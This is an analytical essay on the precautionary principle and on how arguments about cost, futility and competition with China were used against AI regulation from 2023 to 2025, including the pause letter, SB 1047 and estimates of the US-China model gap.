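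*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues against reducing precaution to a single rule. Its example is navigation, where people rely on several precautionary practices that nobody can rank by strength. This is a good reason not to treat Gardiner's conditions as a definition of precaution, but it doesn't show that maximin is wrong when those conditions hold.

### Four objections to maximin

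In a 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin against four objections. One is that Gardiner's principle is trivial, because of course people should remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they can do it for $1. Sunstein largely concedes this, and observes that real precautions are rarely so cheap. The principle is interesting only if it also justifies expensive precautions, and then it matters what people give up.

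Economists objected to Rawls that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. In one example, option A offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects B, which is absurd. Sunstein replies that this example supplies probabilities, while he defends maximin for cases without them. He admits that the objection could work when people know the range of probabilities and the whole range is tiny, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

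*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. Someone who doesn't know the probabilities may act as if they were unfavourable, which philosophers call ambiguity aversion. Someone may also give worse outcomes more weight, whatever they know about the probabilities. Sunstein's defence of maximin relies on ambiguity aversion, so it lapses once good probabilities become available.

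Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argue that an observer can infer the probabilities people implicitly assign from their choices, such as whether to fly or drive. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but it wouldn't follow that the dogs knew the odds. He also imagines an urn holding 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A player wins $1,000 if she draws blue and pays $1,000 if she draws green. An observer could learn something about her from her decision to play, but nothing about the proportions in the urn.

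People often suggest treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, which seems too harsh for the urn, where a player has no reason to favour either colour. The criticism is fairer when the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", which aren't alike in the way that blue and green are. Someone who listed "small catastrophe" and "large catastrophe" separately would put the chance of catastrophe at two thirds instead of one half.

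Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a probability is above 2% and below 30%. He accepts this, and replies only that rare cases do arise and that people are living with some of them now. Maximin therefore rarely applies, since regulators usually know something about the probabilities and should use it.

### What does caution give up?

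Regulators who know only a range of possible benefits may be able to use break-even analysis, working out how large or how likely a benefit has to be to justify its cost. Sunstein gives two easy examples. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. For the same reason, regulators shouldn't ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion.

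Break-even analysis can also be used with a range of probabilities. A $10 billion precaution that would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe breaks even at a 1% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth buying if the chance is between 2% and 30%. If the range were 0.1% to 5%, the analysis wouldn't settle the matter. Sunstein says it also fails when the costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, with no probabilities for either.

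For such cases, Sunstein proposes a rough comparison of payoffs. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is less bad. If the worst outcomes differ only slightly and the best outcomes differ substantially, that choice gives up a lot for very little. Maximin is much more attractive if the difference between the worst outcomes is a matter of life and death. Sunstein also imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours the ban, but a country that can easily bear the loss might sensibly allow the technology.

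This comparison doesn't need probabilities, but people must judge how much worse one outcome is than another. That can be hard when, for example, the outcomes are deaths in a pandemic and the enormous cost of controlling it.

Maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and up to a thousand others that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the society spends a great deal to remove even one of the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the disasters it can confidently expect.

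A different rule, minimax regret, counts what people lose through caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm land animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the outcomes are as follows:

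| | Only the chemical can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add the chemical** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Regret is the gap between what someone gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because that risks a regret of at most 5, while doing nothing risks a regret of 7. Chisholm and Clarke prefer this rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Both sides can reasonably call their choice cautious, so appealing to caution doesn't settle which rule to use.

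Sunstein doesn't offer a rule for every case. He concludes that maximin makes most sense under three conditions:

- The worst case on one side is much worse than the worst case on the other.
- Neither option offers hugely greater gains.
- Choosing caution does not itself bring extreme losses.

He adds that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Artificial intelligence is one of his examples. He says people have to use their judgment in the hardest cases.

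With the invented payoffs for the flaw-finding model, holding back improves the worst case by 40, from −100 to −60, and lowers the best case by the same amount, from +40 to 0. If nobody knows the probabilities, Sunstein's conditions don't clearly favour either choice.

### Posner's prices

Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, kept to cost-benefit analysis in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, but argued that governments were doing far too little about extreme dangers. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low estimate, which gives a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction each year an expected cost of $60 million a year. One of his examples was the unlikely possibility that collisions in a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. He also proposed a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival.

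Posner also ran the calculation in reverse. If a government won't spend more than $4 million a year to remove a danger of extinction, it is behaving as though the yearly chance were no higher than about one in 150 million. Voters can then ask whether it has any grounds for believing that. The calculation reveals the government's implicit estimate, but it doesn't supply a probability where nobody has one. The result also depends on the dollar value placed on extinction, which someone who cares about future generations could reasonably set a thousand times higher.

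### Taleb on ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, thinks cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for catastrophes. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) want to avoid the "paranoia and paralysis" that critics associate with precaution, so they reserve the principle for harm that spreads through a whole system and ends in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Where the principle applies, nobody may take an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and whoever proposes the action must prove it.

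One of their arguments is about repetition. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the table, so he should care about his chance of going broke at any point, not just on the next bet. If each exposure carries the same independent chance p of ruin, then:

chance of ruin after n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 10% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again, and will eventually be ruined.

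The mathematics is right, but the conclusion holds only if p, the chance of ruin from each exposure, doesn't fall quickly. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000. A society that keeps making a technology safer may therefore not face the near-certain ruin that the gambler does.

They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is in effect infinite. Any nonzero chance of infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This applies only to large-scale ruin. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, from the website of Taleb's co-author Rupert Read, gives the example of crossing a road. At worst, a car hits the pedestrian, which is terrible for her but doesn't spread, so ordinary risk management is enough.

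Taleb and colleagues regard harm from nuclear power as comparatively limited and well understood, but they call for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Parrott Lab, a plant-science laboratory at the University of Georgia, summarises their fear as a sequence in which modified genes make a crop so attractive that farmers plant it all over the world, then a new disease destroys it and humanity starves. The laboratory objects that this ignores biological constraints. When another critic raised biological questions, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) replied in *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* that they had not done the kind of statistical analysis that relies on biological experiments. But whether harm could spread through the world's food supply is partly a biological question, so probability theory alone can't show that the exception applies.

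Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples of uncertain catastrophe. Gardiner used the crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster used nuclear power in 1983. This doesn't refute maximin, but it suggests that people can be too quick to apply the exception to a new technology. Taleb and colleagues wouldn't be persuaded, because they don't accept a harmless record so far as evidence against ruin. They are right that nobody can learn from a fatal event. Still, they trust natural variation because life has survived it for three billion years, and nobody can test a new technology for that long.

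### Thierer's list

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks the law should generally permit new technologies unless someone shows that they are harmful. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or that directly threaten people's lives or physical safety. He says autonomous weapons meet this test and some police uses of profiling algorithms may already meet it. He also accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technologies.

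Thierer doesn't make clear how many of these features a harm must have. If one is enough, the list covers cars and kitchen knives, which threaten life and limb. If a harm needs all of them, the list leaves out any catastrophe that is distant or of unknown probability, the kind for which Sunstein defends maximin. Thierer also requires critics of an AI system to prove the risk with a cost-benefit analysis, so he probably intends something closer to requiring all of the features.

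The critics' tests differ most in how they treat probability and the cost of caution:

| | What triggers the exception | Role of probability | Role of the cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunstein, irreversible harm** | A permanent loss, when people expect to learn more | Helps to set the value of waiting | Must be less than the option value |
| **Sunstein, maximin for catastrophe** | A much worse worst case on one side | Unknown, or nearly so | Must not be extreme |
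| **Gardiner** | A realistic but unacceptable outcome | Unknown or very unreliable | People must care little about it |
| **Posner** | A very large expected loss | Needs an estimate, or a break-even figure | Counts in full |
| **Taleb and colleagues** | Irreversible ruin of a whole system | Any genuine chance is enough | Can never outweigh ruin |
| **Thierer** | One or more features from his list | High probability is one of the features | Counts in full |

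These writers would respond differently to a catastrophe that may be decades away and whose probability nobody can estimate. Gardiner would support precautions if people cared little about what they gave up. Sunstein would accept a greater sacrifice, and Taleb would accept almost any sacrifice if the harm could ruin a whole system. Posner would ask how likely the catastrophe had to be to justify the expense. Thierer, on the strict reading, would not apply extreme controls.

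### Manson and the rival gods

If an exception for catastrophes requires too little evidence, the self-defeat objection returns. The philosopher Neil Manson showed this in 2002, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains his argument. Like Steel after him, Manson divides a precautionary principle into a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. What he calls the "catastrophe principle" combines catastrophic harm with the weakest possible evidence. It requires precautions if, for all anyone knows, an activity could lead to catastrophe.

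Manson compares this to Pascal's wager, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. A familiar reply is that there might be a different god, who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. If the mere possibility of punishment counts as a reason, it is a reason both to believe and not to believe. In the same way, anyone can imagine how a precaution might end in catastrophe. A ban on a modified crop could cause a famine, the famine could cause a war, and the war could become nuclear.

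Infinite harms make this problem worse. If a ban has any chance of leading to ruin, its expected harm is infinite too, and comparing expected harms no longer shows which choice is better. Taleb and colleagues can reply that some risks have practically zero probability, but they also hold that uncertainty about whether a probability is zero is enough to make the expected harm infinite. If so, they can't easily exclude the nuclear war from the calculation.

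Gardiner can exclude it because he considers only realistic threats. Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can set such a requirement at the right level. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, almost every risky activity counts as a threat. If the principle requires a lot of evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant to cover.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Resnik that falls between these extremes. Resnik asks whether scientific arguments make a threat plausible, for instance because the threat fits with what we already know or has a precedent. People can answer that without knowing how probable the threat is. Severe global warming would pass this test, since scientists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat, while the nuclear war over a banned crop would probably fail.

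Some dangers created by precaution would also qualify for the exception, such as malaria after a ban on DDT. If the risk created by a precaution is as plausible and catastrophic as the risk it is meant to prevent, neither option has a much worse worst case, so Sunstein's conditions for maximin do not hold.

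## How was the argument used against restricting AI from 2023 to 2025?

Opponents of AI regulation were warning about the dangers of precaution well before any proposal to pause AI drew wide attention. They made three claims, often in the same document. The first, taken from Sunstein, was that precaution is incoherent because it forbids its own measures. The second was that a particular restriction would sacrifice too many lives, or too much money or national power. The third was that restricting AI was futile because the danger would be just as great afterwards.

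These claims need different support. Someone can argue that precaution is incoherent by logic alone, without knowing anything about AI. Arguing that a restriction causes losses requires some idea of how large they are, and arguing that it is futile requires evidence about who could evade it.

### The case before 2023

*Counterpoint*, a 2018 article by Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan, is mainly about lives lost through delay. They write that slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, led to up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s, and they expect the same problem with driverless cars. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and they thought driverless cars could prevent up to 90% of these deaths. They cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a 5% regulatory delay led to 15,500 extra deaths and a 25% delay led to 112,400.

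Later opponents of restricting AI rarely offered numbers this definite. But those numbers depend on the cars already being safer than human drivers when the delay begins. If they aren't, a delay could save lives. People can check this for cars by counting deaths per mile, but a general-purpose model has no single measure of safety.

In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published a report on ten ways the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI. Most of the ten are economic, such as slower development, higher prices and fewer choices for consumers. Competition with China comes last. The report defines precaution very broadly, to include policies that treat AI as too dangerous to allow, too dangerous until proven safe, or too dangerous "without strict regulatory interventions". Under that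 last criterion, strict rules about car brakes would also count as precaution, though few people would say they lead to paralysis.

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer makes Wildavsky's case for trial and error and adds that rules written in advance can miss harms nobody foresaw. He expects most AI failures to be mundane, so he thinks flexible rules can deal with them.

### The pause letter of March 2023

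The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, gave these critics a much more drastic proposal to attack. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

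Castro replied that the United States should not allow "China to gain an advantage" by pausing, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, he also called it outrageous to compare language models to human cloning and eugenics, which the signatories had listed among technologies society had paused. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told an interviewer that a pause would "simply benefit China", the South China Morning Post reported, but he also wanted everyone to get together and agree on guardrails.

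Both men were objecting to a unilateral pause. The signatories hadn't asked for one, but they did not explain how China would be persuaded to take part. If the American government had imposed the moratorium on its own, as the letter seemed to allow, the moratorium would have bound only companies within that government's reach.

The Future of Life Institute gave a different answer in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which was that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may have been true, but the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, and the institute conceded in the FAQs that the rules it wanted would take longer than six months to develop. If the pause had lasted until the rules were ready, this answer would no longer have applied.

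### Andreessen on code, China and murder

In June 2023, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, made the fullest case that restricting AI is futile. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* considers five common fears about AI and dismisses four. One is the fear of human extinction, which he calls a category error because AI is not alive and doesn't want anything. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but doesn't think a ban could prevent it. He argues that AI is "math and code" that people can learn from free courses, unlike a rare material such as plutonium, so enforcing a ban would take something like a world government that monitored every computer. He would rather enforce existing criminal laws and use AI for defence.

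Andreessen's argument is strong against a ban on all AI, but the pause letter covered only the largest training runs. The Future of Life Institute said that very few organisations could carry these out, and nobody could do one at home after taking a free course. Andreessen's argument gets stronger over time, though, because training gets cheaper. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the cost of producing a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million two years later. A limit on large training runs may therefore delay access to a capability without preventing it permanently.

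Andreessen adds a sixth risk, which he considers the greatest: that China will achieve "global AI dominance". He wants the West to develop AI as fast as it can. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, his plan would let large companies and start-ups build AI freely, with no barriers to open-source AI and no special protection for large companies.

His warning about China is hard to reconcile with his argument about bans. He says AI, like air, will be everywhere, but if everyone has it, neither country can dominate it. He could reply that everyone will have last year's models while only the leader has the best ones. But then the best models must depend on something scarce, such as chips or expertise, and a government could restrict those models without monitoring every computer.

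Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, shifted from arguing that restricting AI is futile to arguing that it does harm. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He named the precautionary principle as an enemy, called it deeply immoral and claimed that its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power. But the North Sea governments that wrote the principle into their declarations in 1987 and 1990 were worried about pollution in the sea.

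Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) suggested that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped at the lives AI could save and not added a list of enemies. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives AI could end. That seems to me the more important response, because Andreessen counted deaths on only one side. A rule against ever slowing AI because slowing might cause deaths has the same fault as strong precaution. Going ahead might cause deaths too, so the rule, applied consistently, would also forbid going ahead.

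### Broughel's framework

Few people in this debate explicitly called the precautionary principle incoherent. One who did was James Broughel, the economist who co-wrote the highest of the estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death. In *Rules for Robots*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute in 2023, he cites Sunstein for the view that the principle is incoherent and offers no particular guidance, and he calls the proposed pause a misguided attempt to apply it.

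Most of his case consists of other arguments, though. He wants regulators to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives and rank them, for instance by comparing the risks each measure reduces with the risks it increases. He thinks the pause fails at the first step, because the signatories assumed with little evidence that more computing power means more danger. He also warns that a pause could hold back well-intentioned developers while rogue states and terrorists caught up, and that hasty regulation could let China overtake the United States.

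Like Thierer, Broughel makes an exception. He accepts strict controls when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He also warns against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone justifies any expense by pointing to a tiny chance of human extinction. He suggests demanding evidence that the problem is real and the proposed solution would work.

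Broughel then argues, much as Wildavsky did, that resilience should be the default. He sets out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. The scenarios differ in whether such AI is possible, how dangerous it is and whether prevention is feasible. Resilience is the better choice in four of them, but in those four the AI is impossible, the AI is harmless or prevention can't succeed, and hardly anyone would choose prevention in such cases. The dispute is about the other four, where either strategy might be better, so the scenarios don't settle it.

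### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the target of the argument shifted from an open letter to a bill, California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

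Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill in a letter to the senator in August 2024. He warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also argued that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models, and that one set of federal rules would do more than a patchwork of state laws to keep the United States in the lead.

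Investors were more worried about start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, organised a letter from more than a hundred of them. They warned that if developers were liable for what other people did with their models, fewer would build models or share them openly. The cost threshold exempted almost every start-up from the bill's direct duties, so their best argument was that large companies might stop releasing the open models that many start-ups build on.

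Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. After they made changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He agreed with OpenAI that regulation could do harm, but differed on how much this bill would do.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He warned in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. This is a proper risk-risk argument, because people who feel protected may take fewer precautions. But it is a better argument for covering more models than for a veto, which left the large models unregulated as well. Newsom also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is close to the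 weak precautionary principle. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### Paris and Washington in early 2025

US Vice President JD Vance brought the argument to an international audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but he named no level of danger that would justify a restriction.

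Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. It agreed that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, but it also wanted governments to support independent testing for serious risks and to make developers disclose how they managed those risks.

OpenAI put the rivalry with China at the centre of its submission to the White House in March 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently released a model close to the best American ones, and OpenAI wrote that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated with it voluntarily. It also asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had such data and American ones did not. The argument about China can be used against any rule that makes American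 AI development slower or more expensive, including rules that have nothing to do with precaution, such as copyright law.

In April, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said of the race with China, "We must win", according to Semafor (2025). He wanted American companies to focus on growth rather than stifle innovation over possible harmful uses.

Amodei accepted the premise but drew a different conclusion. In the same interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down "absolutely correct". He feared that if the two countries were evenly matched, neither would dare to slow down, whatever the danger. He proposed widening the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, then using part of that lead to work on safety. With a two-year lead, he said, American developers might spend six months making sure their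 systems were safe and still be ahead.

His reasoning depends heavily on the size of the lead. Losing six months would reduce a two-year lead to a year and a half, but it would turn a four-month lead into a two-month deficit for the United States. His reasoning also shows that someone can take the danger from China seriously and still support some restraint, as long as it takes less time than the country can spare.

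### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that dozens of conflicting state laws would slow American companies in the race with China.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* in June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI was changing too fast for anyone to know what rules it would need in ten years, and that Congress was proposing to block state laws with no national policy to replace them. He suggested a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. The proposal is consistent with what he said about China, since a company can publish its safety tests without delaying its next model by much.

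The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Trump administration kept trying to block state AI laws, and in December the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The stated reason was again that American companies needed freedom from burdensome state rules to win.

When fifty states try different AI laws, they can learn from one another's mistakes. A ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws would have prevented that learning, even though critics of precaution such as Thierer and Wildavsky usually favour this kind of trial and error. It would also have given up the option to respond quickly to new harms, although Congress could have repealed it. Its supporters reasonably replied that complying with fifty different sets of laws at once is expensive for a company.

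### Which claims did they make?

Most of the people in these disputes argued that restrictions were too burdensome. The table simplifies their positions, because several opposed more than one measure.

| Speaker | Countervailing risk named | Measure opposed | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 2019 | Slower growth, fewer benefits, weaker competition with China | Bans, proof of safety and strict regulation | Cost |
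| Thierer, 2018 and 2022 | Deaths from delay, lost learning | Precaution as the default for AI | Cost |
| Castro and Schmidt, 2023 | Advantage to China | The six-month pause | Cost |
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Chinese dominance, loss of freedom | A ban on AI | Futility and cost |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | Deaths that AI could have prevented | Any slowing of AI | Cost |
| Broughel, 2023 | Advantage to China and malicious actors | The pause, licensing | Incoherence and cost |
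| OpenAI, 2024 | Slower innovation, engineers leaving California | SB 1047 | Cost |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, 2024 | Fewer start-ups and open models | SB 1047 | Cost |
| Newsom, 2024 | False sense of security, less innovation | SB 1047 | Partial futility and cost |
| Vance, 2025 | Loss of a new industry | "Excessive" regulation | Cost |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Advantage to China | State AI laws, copyright limits | Cost |
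| Midha, 2025 | Losing the race with China | Limits based on possible misuse | Cost |
| Supporters of the moratorium, 2025 | Advantage to China, conflicting rules | State AI laws | Cost |
| Amodei, 2025 | Advantage to China | Slowing without a sufficient lead | Cost |

Sunstein's claim that the precautionary principle is incoherent played almost no part in the fights over legislation. Accepting it wouldn't settle whether a governor should sign SB 1047, because the bill's supporters could defend the bill by weighing costs and benefits. The decisive question was how large the costs would be, and the public statements contained very few estimates of them.

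### Did commercial interest shape the argument?

Andreessen compared his opponents to the "Baptists and bootleggers" who supported the American prohibition of alcohol. The Baptists believed in it, while the bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. In his view, some people who warn about AI are sincere, but others earn a living from the warnings, and large companies want regulation that will shut out their competitors. Broughel thought licensing might shut out start-ups and open-source developers, because they could least afford to comply. Vance also told his audience in Paris to be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety regulation.

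Critics can also point to the financial interests of the people who opposed regulation. Andreessen's firm profits when the AI companies it has invested in grow. Axios described ITIF as "industry-funded" when it quoted Castro. OpenAI asked for relief from laws that would have cost it money. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so the export controls Amodei favoured would also have helped his own company. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI regulation.

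These people also had unusual access to politicians. In October 2023, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would have him as a star guest at his forum on AI. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, reported Andreessen saying that these conversations change once someone mentions China. His remark shows that the argument persuades politicians, which gives anyone with a commercial reason to oppose a rule an incentive to use it, though it doesn't show that Andreessen was insincere.

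OpenAI's change of position is better evidence that interests mattered. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By then the company had grown much larger, and Washington had become much less friendly to regulation. But DeepSeek had also shown that China was closer than many people thought. That was a legitimate reason to worry more about falling behind, so the change could reflect that worry, OpenAI's interests, or both.

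People's interests also don't always predict their positions. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and started an AI company a few months later, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would probably have covered that company's models. He may have wanted to slow his competitors down, but self-interest could have explained opposition to the bill just as easily.

Andreessen himself wrote that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that we should consider their arguments on the merits. He is right, although he went on to call his opponents a cult. Whether China would gain from an American pause doesn't depend on who profits from saying so. Motive matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. A company that says a safety rule will delay its next model by six months knows far more about its own work than legislators do, and it has a reason to exaggerate. Legislators should then ask for the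 calculation, or look for a competitor who faces the same rule and disagrees. With SB 1047, that competitor was Anthropic, which would also have had to comply and thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

People's interests can also influence which side effects they mention, which makes the bias that Rascoff and Revesz complained about more likely. For example, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz warned about lost innovation, but a serious accident could also set the industry back by destroying public trust. A rule that prevented such an accident would therefore protect innovation.

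### Were the measures strong precaution?

The pause letter came closest. It said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and it called for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This puts the burden of proof on developers and sets a very high standard. If the standard covers precautions as well as AI systems, Sunstein's objection applies, because nobody could have shown that the pause itself was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. But a footnote in the letter cited as a precedent an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much lower standard. The letter also exempted most AI research and all existing products.

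Whether licensing counts as strong precaution depends on what applicants have to show. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, traces the European Union's AI Act to the precautionary principle. The act requires rigorous testing of "high-risk" applications before they reach the market, but its requirements for low-risk ones are much lighter, and a strong precautionary rule would not let most products through so easily.

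SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in accident law, and applied only to very large harms, so it was not strong precaution. Steel's consistency test helps show why the self-defeat objection doesn't apply to the bill. Losing engineers would hurt California but wouldn't cause mass casualties, so a principle that covers only catastrophes of that size would not forbid the bill for driving engineers away. A critic would have had to show that the bill could contribute to an equally serious disaster, perhaps by helping China gain a decisive military advantage. It is hard to see how safety plans and audits for a few very large models would have done that.

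Most of the state laws that Congress tried to suspend were even further from strong precaution. Many dealt with harms that had already happened, such as fake sexual images of real people and the unauthorised imitation of singers' voices, so justifying them doesn't require a precautionary principle.

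## Does restraint hand the lead to a rival?

The danger that opponents of AI restrictions named most often was that China would overtake the United States. A restriction can have that effect only if four things are true:

1. It slows American developers down.
2. Chinese developers don't slow down too.
3. The delay uses up the American lead.
4. Losing the lead does damage that the United States can't undo by retaking it.

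The claim fails if any of these four steps is false. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

Disclosure rules and delayed releases barely slow training, so they don't get past the first step. If a single company pauses, the rival that overtakes it may well be American, which leaves the national lead where it was. The claim is much more plausible for a pause that covers every American developer and no Chinese ones. In that case, some simple arithmetic connects the second and third steps:

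lead after t months = L − (r − v) × t

How long an American lead lasts under a restriction depends on its initial size and on how fast American and Chinese developers each progress. If American developers start six months ahead and stop completely while China continues at its normal speed, the lead is gone in six months. If Chinese progress drops to half speed during the stop, the United States is still three months ahead at that point. If American developers slow to half speed instead of stopping, and China continues at its normal speed, the lead lasts a year.

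### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones take a Chinese model's test score and find the date when an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, from 3 December. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the best of them is a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out. The estimate therefore depends partly on when it is made.

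The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap in the spring. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested at that point, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

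CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which gave each model a single ability score. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

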